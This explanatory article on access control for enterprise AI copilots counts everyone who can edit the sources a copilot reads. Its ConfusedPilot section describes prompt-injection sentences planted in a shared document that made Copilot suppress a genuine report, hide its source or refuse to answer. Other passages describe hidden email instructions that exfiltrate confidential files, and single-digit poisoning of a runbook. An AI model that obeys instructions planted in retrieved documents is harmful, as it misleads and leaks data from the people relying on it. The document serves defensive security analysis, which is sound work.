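In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out rules for secrecy in military computer systems, where every person and file has a level. Kenneth Biba published *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* in 1977 at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. In Biba's model, the levels measure trustworthiness instead, and the rules are reversed.

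| | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| What a level measures | How secret something is | How trustworthy something is |
| A person may not read | Anything above their level | Anything below their level |
| A person may not write to | Anything below their level | Anything above their level |
| What this prevents | Secrets reaching people without clearance | Unreliable material changing reliable material |

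Bell and LaPadula's rules don't stop people from writing to files above their clearance level. A clerk without clearance may add a report to a secret file that the clerk can't open, because this reveals no secrets. Similarly, people can write to the phishing mailbox without being able to read it. A system can therefore follow the secrecy rules and still let the least trusted people write to its most secret files.

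Biba's strict rules would prevent a copilot that serves security analysts from reading a phishing report, which would make it much less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a milder form, in which the reader's trust level drops to that of the material. Under this form, an AI agent may no longer authorise actions that require a high level of trust once its model has read untrusted text. The copilot could still summarise the phishing report for the analyst, but it couldn't then act on the report by disconnecting a server.

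If *i*(*p*) is the trust level of principal *p*, a cautious way to rate a document is by its least trusted writer, and an answer by its least trusted document:

*i*(*d*) = the lowest *i*(*p*) among all *p* in *E*(*d*)

*i*(answer) = the lowest *i*(*d*) among the documents the model received

Neither line uses *R*(*d*), so an organisation needs *E*(*d*), rather than the reader lists, to work out how far to trust an answer. Some experimental systems label data for both secrecy and trustworthiness. *SPA* (2026) describes one called FIDES, which tracks both for everything the model has read so far and blocks any tool call that breaks a rule for either. Such systems depend on someone having labelled the sources correctly.

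Researchers also measure the two kinds of protection separately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, sorted 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems by what each one mainly measured. Twenty-six measured whether the system kept restricted documents from people without permission, and 47 measured whether it resisted manipulation or credited its sources correctly. Thirty-nine of the 118 studies assumed an attacker who could write to the documents.

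Access checks were very good at preventing leaks when the system made them early. In one test, a check inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. In another, a system that fetched passages first and checked permissions afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1 percent of queries. But Liu and colleagues warn that such results don't carry over from one kind of protection to another. A leak rate of zero doesn't show that a system resists poisoned documents, because the test doesn't include any.

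*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, proposes a stricter limit on reading. It considers an employee whose assistant drafts a reply to a colleague's email. The colleague has hidden instructions in the email that make the assistant fetch confidential documents and conceal their contents in the reply. To prevent this, the paper proposes that an assistant use only documents that everyone in the exchange may read. If *P* is the set of people involved, a document *d* qualifies only if all of *P* is in *R*(*d*).

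This rule would stop the leak and would tend to shrink the write surface, since fewer documents would qualify. But the colleague's email is part of the exchange, and both people have permission to read it. If it contains a false telephone number instead of hidden instructions, it passes the check.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, describes systems that set write as well as read permissions on the knowledge base for each role. These rules limit who can change the index directly, but not who can edit a wiki that feeds it. Mohanty and colleagues note that FAISS, a widely used search library, has no built-in document ownership or write permissions, so the software around it has to provide them.

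### ConfusedPilot

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 with documents in SharePoint. They showed that someone who can write to the copilot's sources can attack it even when its checks on readers work as intended. Their attacker is an employee who can store a document on the company's drive and share it with colleagues, but can't touch the model, the victim's question or the victim's other files.

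The paper illustrates the attacks with an invented company. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report showing that sales of fleece jackets are up. Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot about those sales before deciding whether to expand. Eve, who works under Alice, wants the company to pull out of the region, so she writes a similar report with lower figures and shares it with Alice and Bob. Bob has permission to read both reports, so trimming removes neither.

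Eve's first attempt failed because Copilot gave Bob both sets of figures, named both authors and linked to both reports. Bob could see that one set had to be wrong, and Eve would have had to explain hers.

She did better with a few added sentences. The table shows what happened.

| What Eve did | Copilot's reply to Bob |
|---|---|
| Added that her report "trumps all other documents" | Only Eve's figures, with a link to her report |
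| Also asked Copilot not to cite the report, for privacy reasons | Eve's figures without a source |
| Also marked the report as confidential | A refusal to answer, although Alice's report was available |
| Deleted a plain version of the fake report | Eve's figures for a short time, with a dead link |

The last result is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt. The deleted report contained no instructions to Copilot, yet Bob saw only Eve's figures. The researchers don't explain the difference.

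In a fifth attack, someone shares a confidential document by mistake and quickly withdraws it, but Copilot has already indexed it and can keep revealing its contents. The researchers also showed that false text can spread. If Bob saves Copilot's false answer in a new document, Copilot may later use that document as a source, even after Eve deletes hers.

To time the attacks, RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled SharePoint with documents made from the HotpotQA question set. With one malicious document and 100 genuine ones on the topic, the "trumps" sentence took effect after 74 seconds. With 50 malicious documents and 500 genuine ones, it took nearly seven minutes. Text from a deleted fake report stayed in the answers for about 42 seconds, and text from a deleted genuine document stayed for almost three minutes.

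One test varied how much the attacker could read. With five malicious documents and 500 genuine ones, an attacker who could read all the genuine documents waited 336 seconds for the answer to change. The attack still worked when the attacker could read only half of them, but it took 587 seconds. The evaluation gives times rather than success rates, so it doesn't show how often each sentence would have failed.

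The name comes from the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that also held the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler, using its own permission, overwrote the records.

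In ConfusedPilot, Eve had no right to edit or delete Alice's report, but a sentence in Eve's own document made Copilot leave the report out of its answer to Bob. The ServiceNow test described earlier is even closer to Hardy's case, since a ticket from a low-privileged account made agents act with an administrator's rights. No confused deputy is involved when a ticket contains a wrong telephone number but no instructions, because the copilot does what the analyst asked, using a bad source.

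Since 2024, Microsoft has improved how its search products handle read permissions. The SharePoint preview for Azure AI Search came a year after ConfusedPilot, and a 2026 update added SharePoint's site groups and the automatic refresh for files with their own permissions, according to Microsoft. In an index built this way, faster updates shorten how long someone can still see a document after losing access to it. They don't block Eve's report, because Bob had permission to read it.

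Eve's instructions to the model also remain a problem. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for testing attacks, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. An attacker may no longer need instructions, though. The passages that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested work by explaining away the correct answer, which Eve's first report didn't do. However, their scoring would have counted Eve's failed attempt as a success because the wrong figures appeared in the reply.

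Eve's other difficulty was that Alice's report still existed and contradicted hers. Someone with edit rights to Alice's report could have changed it instead. Mohanty and colleagues describe work on insiders who change one number in a genuine document, such as raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The vectors for the two versions had a similarity above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match, so the retriever finds the altered document as easily as the original. If one of the runbook's 92 editors changed a digit in the emergency telephone number, the analyst's copilot could give the wrong number and correctly cite the runbook.

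## How to compute the full set of writers

A person can trace the writers of a single runbook by hand, but a copilot may read thousands of items, and many routes to write access cross several systems. For example, a wiki page may take its text from a spreadsheet whose editors belong to a group in the company directory, and the service desk may be able to reset those editors' passwords. A program can follow all these routes if someone first records the permissions as a graph.

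### The permission graph

A graph is a set of nodes (points) joined by edges (lines). In a permission graph, the nodes are people, groups, applications, credentials and items, and each edge points from one node to another that it controls. Seven kinds of edge cover the routes described so far.

| Edge | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Member of | Person, program or group | Group |
| Can edit | Person, program or group | Item |
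| Can add members | Person, program or group | Group |
| Can change permissions | Person, program or group | Item, folder or site |
| Can reset the credentials of | Person, program or group | Account |
| Holds a token for | Person or program | Application or account |
| Is copied into | Item | Item |

The direction matters. Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, explains why a membership edge runs from the user to the group: members gain the group's rights, but a group gains no control over its members. If a chain of edges leads from a person to an item, that person can cause the item's text to change. The effective writers of an item *d* are therefore

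*E*(*d*) = all people and programs with a path to *d*.

Groups and credentials lie on these paths, but the count leaves them out because they can't act by themselves.

Each node needs a unique identifier. Robbins advises against usernames and email addresses and recommends the systems' own permanent IDs. An analyst may have separate accounts in the directory, the ticket system and the chat service. These accounts should stay separate nodes because they have different rights, but each needs a link to its owner so that the count includes the analyst only once.

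Sites and folders should have nodes too, because otherwise a backup program that can write to a million files would need a million edges. With "contains" edges from each site to its folders and from each folder to its files, the program needs only one edge, to the top of the hierarchy. If a file stops inheriting its folder's permissions, the folder's editors lose the access they had through the folder, but the backup program can still write to the file and so needs a separate edge to it.

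Some rights work only in combination, such as an app's Sites.Selected permission and its role on a site. If the graph treated either one as enough, it would include apps that can't write to the site. BloodHound, which maps attack routes through company directories, solves a similar problem by dividing edges into two classes. According to SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges*, its path search follows only edges that let an attacker take control. The graph also records rights that are harmless alone, and where two of them together give control, BloodHound adds a new edge that the search can follow. A map of writers can likewise record the permission and the role separately and add a "can edit" edge only where it finds both.

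### Searching backwards

To find the writers of an item, a program starts at the item and follows the edges backwards.

1. It marks the item as seen and puts it in a queue.
2. It takes the next node from the queue and looks up every edge that ends there.
3. For each of those edges, it checks the node at the other end. If it hasn't seen that node before, it marks the node, notes the edge and adds the node to the queue.
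4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

*E*(*d*) is the set of people and programs the search has marked. The edges it recorded form a shortest route from each of them to the item, so an administrator can see why a name is on the list.

This method is called breadth-first search. The program adds each node to the queue and looks at each edge at most once, so for *n* nodes and *m* edges the running time is proportional to *n* + *m*. In 2007, researchers at Microsoft built a real company's graph, which had 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 edges. Searching a graph that size takes at most about 4.9 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

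To find the whole write surface for a user, the program starts with every item in *D*(*u*) in the queue and runs one search. Listing the writers of each item separately takes longer, because *k* items need *k* searches. For 100,000 items in a graph of that size, this could take nearly 500 billion steps. But most files inherit their permissions, so the program can search once for each distinct set of permissions and incoming copies, and reuse the result.

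The search records only one path for each writer, but a writer may have several. Someone who can edit a runbook through two groups can still edit it after leaving one of them, so the administrator has to run the search again after any change to the permissions to see who has lost write access.

### When the question has no general answer

The search is fast because it looks only at current permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied the much harder problem of whether someone could ever gain a right.

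The model represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the rights in the cells. Users and programs also have columns, since one can have rights over another. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and files. The system is "safe" for a right, such as the right to edit, if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't have it.

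Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system. They showed how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user stands for one cell of the tape, and ownership links each cell to the next. The rights a user holds over itself record the symbol in that cell and, at the machine's current position, the machine's state. The commands change these rights as the machine would change its tape, and they create a new user whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict that for every machine, so none can decide safety for every permission system.

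Restricted systems are easier, though not always by much. If each command makes only one change, the question is decidable. But this restriction rules out ordinary file creation, which makes a file and gives its creator ownership. Harrison and colleagues classed the one-change case as NP-complete when the commands are part of the input, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast for all inputs. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the proof. If the commands can't create anything, the question is also decidable, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

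Any count of writers has to decide how to treat a file's owner, who can give the right to edit to anyone. Under the test in the 1976 paper, a system that allows sharing would always fail for this reason, so the researchers remove the owner, and anyone else they trust not to pass the right on, before they run the test. The backward search doesn't need this step, because it counts the owner of a page as a writer but doesn't count a stranger until the owner adds them.

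### The take-grant model

The take-grant model gets quick answers by fixing the rules in advance. It is a graph of users and files, with edges that show who has which rights over what. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules for changing it:

- take: a user with the "take" right over a node can copy any right that node has;
- grant: a user with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right the user has;
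- create: a user can create a new node and have any rights over it;
- remove: a user can give up rights over a node.

Under these rules, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges whether someone could ever obtain a given right. Bishop (1988) notes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that this holds even if users can create any number of new nodes.

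The basic test is too broad for counting writers because it assumes that everyone cooperates. In most companies, any employee could become an editor of almost any page if its owner agreed. Snyder therefore also defines theft, in which nobody who already has the right gives it away. To steal the right to edit a runbook, someone must be able to get the take right over a node that has it. The power to reset an analyst's password is much like the take right over the analyst's account, so a dishonest office manager with that power could steal the analyst's editing rights.

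Snyder also works out the smallest number of users who must take part, which he calls the conspiracy. A chain of take rights that all point the same way needs only one conspirator. Most paths the backward search finds are of this kind, so its list consists of people who could change the text without an accomplice. A larger conspiracy could include many more people, but at least one member would already be on the list.

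### Text that travels without a permission

An email from a stranger can end up on a wiki page that the stranger can't open, and permissions alone don't explain how. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) extends the take-grant model to cover such cases. It distinguishes *de jure* transfer, in which someone gains the authority to read a file, from *de facto* transfer, in which someone gets the information without necessarily gaining that authority. In the paper's example, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, and Baker reads the copy.

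They describe four ways for information to move.

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Post | One user writes to a place that another user reads |
| Pass | A user reads from one place and writes to another |
| Spy | A user reads from a second user, who reads from somewhere else |
| Find | A user writes to a second user, who writes to somewhere else |

In this model, a "user" can also be a program, so the pass rule describes a workflow that reads tickets and adds a summary of them to a wiki page. The "is copied into" edge represents this kind of workflow. Information can't move from one file to another unless a person or program transfers it. Bishop and Snyder show that breadth-first search can also test whether information could reach one node from another, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

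Applied strictly, the pass rule would make nearly everyone a writer. An analyst who reads tickets and edits the runbook could copy text from any ticket into the runbook, so anyone who can email the ticket queue would have a path to it. Such copying does happen, but an analyst has a chance to check a telephone number before pasting it in, while a nightly script doesn't. A useful map therefore leaves out copying by hand and has "is copied into" edges only for software, including AI agents, that copies text without a person's approval.

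### Heat-ray and BloodHound

Security researchers have used permission graphs for years to study account takeover. The 2007 graph comes from *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), which studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The paper focuses on attackers who break into one computer, use the accounts of people logged in there to control other computers, and repeat the process.

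The nodes were machines, accounts and security groups. Edges showed which accounts had logged in to which machines, which accounts belonged to which groups, and which accounts and groups had administrator rights on which machines. Group memberships made up 82 percent of the edges. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random and found that an attacker who started from any of 981 of them could reach more than 1,000 others.

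Heat-ray, their program, looked for permissions whose removal would cut off the most routes. It sampled shortest paths through the graph, counted how many crossed each edge, and proposed changes for an administrator to accept or reject. It then used the administrator's decisions to estimate which other changes would be acceptable. After ten rounds, with 9,000 proposals and 1,745 accepted changes, only 41 of 1,000 random starting machines still led to more than 1,000 others. The process took less than three hours. The researchers calculated this improvement from the graph and judged the proposals by guidelines they had developed with administrators. They studied only one organisation.

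Simpler rules did much worse. One rule took administrator rights away from groups that had both many members and rights on many machines. It changed 167 groups, slightly more than Heat-ray did, but left more than 503 dangerous starting points. Combining it with a rule that restricted where powerful accounts could log in left more than 240. A company that wants fewer writers could therefore do better by removing the edges on the most paths to its runbooks than by starting with its largest groups.

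BloodHound made this kind of analysis widely available. According to SpecterOps' *bloodhound-docs*, attackers and defenders use it to find hidden routes through Azure and Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for company networks. The first version had only users, computers and groups as nodes, and three kinds of edge. The current version has many more, and several match the edges needed here: MemberOf, AddMember, WriteDacl (can change permissions), ForceChangePassword and AZAddSecret (can add a secret to an application). In SpecterOps' example, a service desk group can change Bob's password without knowing the old one, then log in as Bob and use his rights.

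A company that already uses BloodHound therefore has part of its map of writers. The standard edges don't cover text copied from one document to another, so someone has to add edges for that. SpecterOps provides a way to add new kinds of nodes and edges, and lists extensions for other systems, including the password manager 1Password, where a company may keep the passwords of its service accounts.

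*ShareHound* (Gascou, 2025) describes an extension for network shares, the shared folders on a company's own servers. The extension reads the shares' permissions and can then list everyone with write access. Scanning every folder on every share takes a long time, so Gascou recommends going only one or two levels deep when time is short, unless the scan covers just a few selected shares. For a copilot, it would be better to scan only the shares the copilot reads and to scan them completely, since a runbook five folders down may have its own permissions.

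### An invented company with 4,000 staff

The following example shows how the count grows. The company has 4,000 staff, including a security team of 12. Its security copilot reads three sources:

- a ransomware runbook on the security team's public SharePoint site;
- a ticket queue that accepts mail from anyone;
- a copy of a community threat feed that anyone can join.

Three integrations can write to these sources. A script copies phone numbers from a spreadsheet into the runbook every night. A backup product can restore files on any SharePoint site. A connector copies new reports from the threat feed.

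The permission pages list six nominal writers: the site's Owners and Members groups and the script's account for the runbook, the security team and service desk groups for the ticket queue, and the connector for the feed copy. Each row of the table adds one kind of edge to those included in the rows above it. The last column shows what the totals would be if the site were private.

| Edge added | Who it leads to | Total, public site | Total, private site |
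|---|---|---|---|
| Can edit | The script, the backup product and the connector | 3 | 3 |
| Member of | All staff if the site is public, or 12 analysts and 30 service desk agents if it is private; 18 contractors with guest accounts | 4,021 | 63 |
| Can add members | 3 staff who manage the service desk group; 2 agency managers who manage the contractors' group | 4,023 | 68 |
| Can change permissions | 5 Microsoft 365 administrators; 2 ticket system administrators | 4,023 | 75 |
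| Can reset the credentials of | 14 office managers who can reset staff passwords; 8 IT staff at the contractors' agency | 4,031 | 97 |
| Holds a token for | 6 developers with the script's password; 4 engineers with the connector's key; 15 people at the backup supplier | 4,046 | 122 |
| Is copied into | 9 coordinators who edit the spreadsheet | 4,046 | 131 |
| Outsiders, counted separately | Anyone who emails the ticket queue or joins the threat feed | No limit | No limit |

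The set of writers has grown from the six nominal ones to 4,046 people and programs, plus an unlimited number of outsiders. A single "Anyone" node can represent the outsiders in the graph, but the total should exclude it because any number for it would be a guess.

On the public site, one group membership accounts for nearly all the writers and hides most of the other routes. If the company made the site private, 124 of the 131 writers in the last column could still edit the runbook, not just the security team. The other seven are the ticket system administrators, the engineers with the connector's key and the connector itself.

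The three people who manage the service desk group show why recording the path is useful. Their names don't appear anywhere on the runbook's permission page. But service desk agents can reset staff passwords, so any of the three could take this route:

manager → can add members → service desk group → can reset the credentials of → analyst's account → member of → site's Members group → can edit → runbook

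Removing one edge can remove many writers. If the company takes the contractors' group out of the site's Members group, it removes 28 writers: the 18 contractors, their two managers and the agency's eight IT staff. The office managers are harder to remove because even if the company stops them from resetting analysts' passwords, they can still reset the password of a coordinator who edits the spreadsheet.

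Making the site private doesn't reduce the copilot's overall write surface, because every employee can still email the ticket queue. It does stop 3,915 employees from rewriting the runbook, though they can still add tickets that may compete with it. To shrink the write surface, the company would also have to limit who can email the queue or keep tickets out of the index until someone has checked them, and do something similar for the feed.

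Some of these paths may not work. If analysts need a security key to log in and office managers can't replace the key, a new password alone won't get an office manager into an analyst's account. Robbins accepts similar errors in BloodHound, whose collector can't read firewall rules, so it includes routes that a firewall might block. The list may also be too short. The backup supplier says that 15 people can use its credential, but the company can't see who could reset those people's passwords, so the search stops at those 15.

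### Where the data comes from

No single report contains all the edges. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan of Microsoft, 2026) describes a SharePoint permission report that covers up to about a million sites as well as OneDrive. The report finds public sites, sharing links, large groups and files that no longer inherit permissions. This is a good start for "can edit" edges, but the company still needs to know who controls the groups and which programs can write.

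Administrators could already find sites that used the special groups "Everyone" and "Everyone except external users". In August, Microsoft (2026) added a report that lists the individual files and other items these groups can access. In the invented company, this report should find the ransomware runbook. It covers only those two groups, though, so it would miss a file that another group of 3,000 people can edit. Microsoft also doesn't say in its announcement whether the report separates people who can edit from people who can only view.

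*ExternalItem.Read.All*, a reference page on a Microsoft permission, names a command, Export-MsIdAppConsentGrantReport, that reports the permissions granted to every app in the organisation. The report provides the apps' "can edit" edges, but not the people who know an app's password or the sites on which a Sites.Selected app has a role.

The same page describes the settings of a Microsoft 365 Copilot connector. One setting can list additional applications allowed to manage the connection and add content to it. An administrator who checks only the connector's main application could therefore miss others that can write to the index.

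| Data | Edges it provides | What else the map needs |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint permission report | Can edit | Group managers, programs and copied text |
| Report on the two "Everyone" groups | Can edit, after checking view and edit rights | Files open to other large groups |
| App permission export | Can edit, for apps | Each app's site roles and the holders of its credentials |
| Connector settings | Can edit, for the index | Writers in the original source |
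| Company directory | Member of, can add members, can reset the credentials of | Groups and accounts in other systems |
| Ticket, mail and feed settings | Is copied into | Scripts and workflows that copy text elsewhere |

Scripts are probably the hardest part, because the only record of what a script copies may be its code, so someone has to ask the teams that run them. Collecting data on this scale can be a large project. Heat-ray relied on three data systems that took the organisation several years of engineering work to build.

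Existing reviews of excessive read access are useful, but they aren't designed to find everyone who can edit a source. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* tells companies to look for confidential documents that too many people can open. A reviewer could reasonably decide that everyone may read a runbook that contains no secrets, and close the review even though everyone can also edit it. The company can avoid this by asking reviewers to approve read and edit access separately.

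The finished map needs strong protection because it shows an attacker the easiest way to each document. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because such data is sensitive. Keeping the map in a folder that the copilot reads would be a mistake.

### Checking the map against edit logs

Edit logs can reveal gaps in the map, because everyone who edited a page must have had write access to it. Suppose the last three months of logs list 60 accounts that changed items the copilot reads, but the search found only 57 of them. If the other three still have access, the map is missing at least one edge. Tracing how those accounts got access may reveal a forgotten group or link that gives it to many others.

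Even if the map matches the logs perfectly, it may be incomplete, because logs record only the routes people have used. A backup program may go years without restoring a runbook, and an attacker may be the first person to reset an analyst's password in order to edit one. An administrator can test some of these routes directly, for example by asking a colleague who appears to have no edit rights to try to change a harmless test page.

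Logs can also provide edges. Heat-ray took its login edges from eight and a half days of records, on the assumption that anyone who had logged in to a machine would do so again. For a sharing link, the company can similarly start with the people who have opened it and record its potential users separately.

Timing can cause errors too. If the group list is from Monday and the list of sharing links is from Friday, the map may combine a membership that ended on Wednesday with a link created on Thursday, showing a path that never existed. Collecting all the data on the same day reduces this problem.

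The map goes out of date quickly. Microsoft warns that excessive access comes back as people create content, join groups and share links, and it advises companies to repeat their assessments periodically, without saying how often. Dunagan and colleagues suggest using Heat-ray to review the past week's changes. Updating the map weekly would also suit a copilot, if the company can collect the data automatically. The administrator then needs to read only the list of new writers and the paths that gave them access.

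Some changes need checking before the weekly run. Connecting a new source, making a site public or approving an app that can write to every site could each add thousands of writers in a minute. The company can run the search on a proposed change to see who would gain write access before anyone approves it.

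## How large the set of writers usually is

No published study seems to have counted the effective writers of the sources a security copilot reads. Researchers who attack these systems assume write access. Tran and colleagues treat as realistic an attacker who can insert documents into the corpus but can't read or delete existing ones. Mohanty and colleagues assume a knowledge base with more than one writer, and count anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as a possible attacker. They don't estimate how many people that would be in a typical company.

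A company's own reports may not help much in counting writers either. SharePoint's permissions report lists each site's "total permissioned users", which Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* defines as all unique users who can access the site and its content. A site that 2,000 people can read but only five of them can edit therefore gets the same number as a site that all 2,000 can edit.

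Many companies haven't even checked who can read their data. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders for ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Ninety-three percent were confident that their governance could support AI responsibly, but only 51 percent had reviewed it across the organisation since turning on Microsoft's AI tools.

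Any estimate of the usual number of writers therefore has to combine evidence about other things, mostly about who can read.

### Files open to all staff

Most figures on broad sharing come from companies that sell tools for finding it. Varonis, one of the largest publishers of such figures, analyses companies' file systems and cloud services. Security Magazine's *More than 1,000 Files Overexposed by Companies* (2019) summarises early Varonis results, and Varonis' *The Great SaaS Data Exposure* (2022) and *State of Data Security Report* (2025) give later ones. The *Data Risk Report* (2025) from Concentric AI, a competitor, uses data from January to June 2025, although its cover is marked "2H 2025".

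| Source | Sample | Finding | Viewing or editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Magazine, on Varonis's 2019 data | 785 companies, 54 billion files | Every employee could access 22 percent of folders | Access of any kind |
| Varonis, 2022 | 717 organisations, 10 billion objects | Every employee could access 10 percent of cloud data | Access of any kind |
| Varonis, 2025 | 1,000 organisations, nearly 10 billion cloud items | At 90 percent of organisations, all employees could reach some sensitive files through Microsoft 365 Copilot | Viewing |
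| Concentric AI, first half of 2025 | Customers in six industries, number not given | 57 percent of the records shared with the whole organisation were sensitive | Access of any kind |

The 2022 Varonis report comes closest to counting the people who can edit, but it gives no separate figure for editing. One page describes organisation-wide access as allowing every employee to create, read, update and delete data, while the glossary defines the term only as files "open to all employees". The average organisation had more than 27,000 sharing links in Microsoft 365, of which 12,803 worked for all staff. If these organisations had kept Edit as the default for links, many of the 12,803 probably allowed editing. The data are four years old, so they are weaker evidence of how common the problem is now.

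The 22 percent from 2019 is a share of folders, while the 10 percent from 2022 is a share of cloud data. The samples also differ, so the two figures aren't evidence that companies became more careful.

Concentric AI's 57 percent is the share of records containing sensitive information among those that companies had shared with everyone. It doesn't measure what share of all records everyone could open. Concentric AI also left out values below 1,000, assuming that those customers had already fixed the problem, which probably raised its averages.

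A more basic problem is that these companies mostly look for sensitive files, such as those with health records or card numbers. A page of escalation contacts may contain nothing sensitive, so it could be open to everyone and not be counted in these figures. Staff also have less reason to restrict such a page, even though a copilot may rely on it every day.

Even a low rate of open editing could put the whole staff in the write surface. Suppose every employee can edit 1 percent of the files a copilot reads, and these files are scattered at random. The chance that a collection of 500 files includes at least one of them is

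1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent.

If each passage has a 1 percent chance of coming from a file everyone can edit, and the model answers a question from five passages in different files, the chance that at least one comes from such a file is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. The whole staff would almost certainly belong to the write surface, but could directly edit material behind only about one answer in twenty.

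Most real files inherit their permissions from a site or folder, so the files that everyone can edit aren't scattered this way. A copilot that reads only one restricted site may have no such files, while on a public team site everyone may be able to edit nearly every file.

Copying a document can increase the number of writers. Concentric AI found that about a quarter of its customers' data were duplicates or near duplicates, an average of 10 million records per organisation. If someone copies a restricted runbook to a public site, the copilot may retrieve either version, so everyone who can edit the copy also counts as a writer.

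### Studies that measured writing separately

In the peer-reviewed study *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) measured separately whether strangers could read from and write to buckets, the containers in which customers of the storage service Amazon S3 keep files. The researchers generated likely bucket names from dictionaries and acronyms, and collected others from the home pages of a million popular websites and from internet domain records. They then used a program to test each bucket.

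In June 2018, anyone on the internet could read 8.46 percent of the 240,461 buckets and write to 2.29 percent. In February of that year, a Los Angeles Times website had served visitors code that mined cryptocurrency, because strangers could overwrite files in the bucket behind it.

These percentages may be too low even for 2018. *Stratosphere* (2023) reports that earlier studies underestimated the problem by focusing on easily guessed bucket names.

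The bucket study shows that read access is a poor substitute for write access, but its ratio can't be used to estimate write access to wikis and shared drives. Applying it to Varonis's 2022 figure would give an estimate that all staff could edit about 2.7 percent of cloud data. However, new S3 buckets are private, and an owner can let people read one without letting them write to it. A public SharePoint team site lets all staff edit by default, so the percentages of data they can read and edit there could be almost the same.

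For software, Valence Security (2023) reported that every organisation had given at least one third party full read and write access to email, files and calendars. On average, 21 integrations per organisation could access all of its company and employee data, though Valence doesn't say how many of them could write to it. Valence sells protection against this risk and the figures are three years old, but they suggest that at least one outside company can usually write to the ordinary mail and files a copilot reads.

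### From a few groups to thousands of people

Dozens of people can have access to a restricted folder, even without counting indirect routes. Varonis' undated article *3 Deadly File Permissions Mistakes* says that one terabyte of files contains, on average, 50,000 folders, of which 2,500 have their own permissions. Each of those 2,500 has an average of four security groups with 15 members each, which gives up to 60 people, or fewer if the groups overlap. These figures again cover any kind of access, and the article doesn't explain how Varonis arrived at them.

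Asking staff which groups they belong to would probably give too low a count. Smetters and Good analysed more than ten years of data on how a company's staff used access controls in its document-sharing systems. Staff rarely changed access rules, but the rules they set were complex. They also belonged to more groups than earlier studies had found by asking people.

An average group size can also mislead. In the organisation that Dunagan and colleagues studied, most security groups were small but a few were very large, and groups with thousands of accounts had administrator rights on some computers. If a company's sites follow a similar pattern, most runbooks will have a modest number of editors and a few will have thousands, so the average won't describe either kind well.

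Indirect control can widen the gap further. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) gives an example from ESXi, VMware's software for running many virtual computers on one machine. When a company connected ESXi to its Microsoft directory, any group named "ESX Admins" automatically received full control of ESXi. Such a group often listed only a few administrators, but in several companies SpecterOps found that faulty permissions let thousands of users gain control of it.

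Varonis's 2022 report describes a smaller case at a national bank. Administrators had made ten copies of the bank's Salesforce system without telling the security team. In those copies, 23 ordinary users could reset other people's passwords and create new users, so they could potentially act through other accounts.

In these cases, a group with a handful of listed members can have thousands of effective members. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because companies that sell security tools have good reason to publish their most striking examples.

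### Machine identities per person

Security companies often express the number of programs as a ratio of machine identities to human ones. Machine identities include service accounts, keys, certificates, cloud roles and AI agents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), based on a survey of 2,930 security leaders, puts the ratio at 109 to 1. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, the surveyed organisations expected machine identities to grow by 77 percent and human identities by 56 percent.

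Other estimates are much lower. Security Point Break's *The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer* cites 80 machine identities per person from the consultancy KPMG, and a range of 25 to 50 that was common at a 2026 industry conference. Tom Spring, who wrote the article, argues that when sellers disagree by a factor of three, "that's not a measurement". Palo Alto Networks' figure is more than four times the lowest of these.

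The companies may be counting different things. One might count a program once, while another counts each of its keys and certificates. The organisations will also differ, since a software company presumably runs far more automated jobs per employee than a law firm.

Even an exact ratio wouldn't say how many programs can write to a copilot's sources. For that, one also needs the share of machine identities that can change the indexed text. If a company has *S* staff, *r* machine identities per person and a share *w* that can write, then

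machine writers = *S* × *r* × *w*.

A company with 4,000 staff has 100,000 machine identities at a ratio of 25, and 436,000 at a ratio of 109. If one in 100,000 of these can write to the sources, the company has between one and four machine writers. If one in 100 can, it has between 1,000 and 4,360. The disagreement about *r* changes the result about fourfold, while this range for *w* changes it a thousandfold. None of these ratios comes with a value for *w*.

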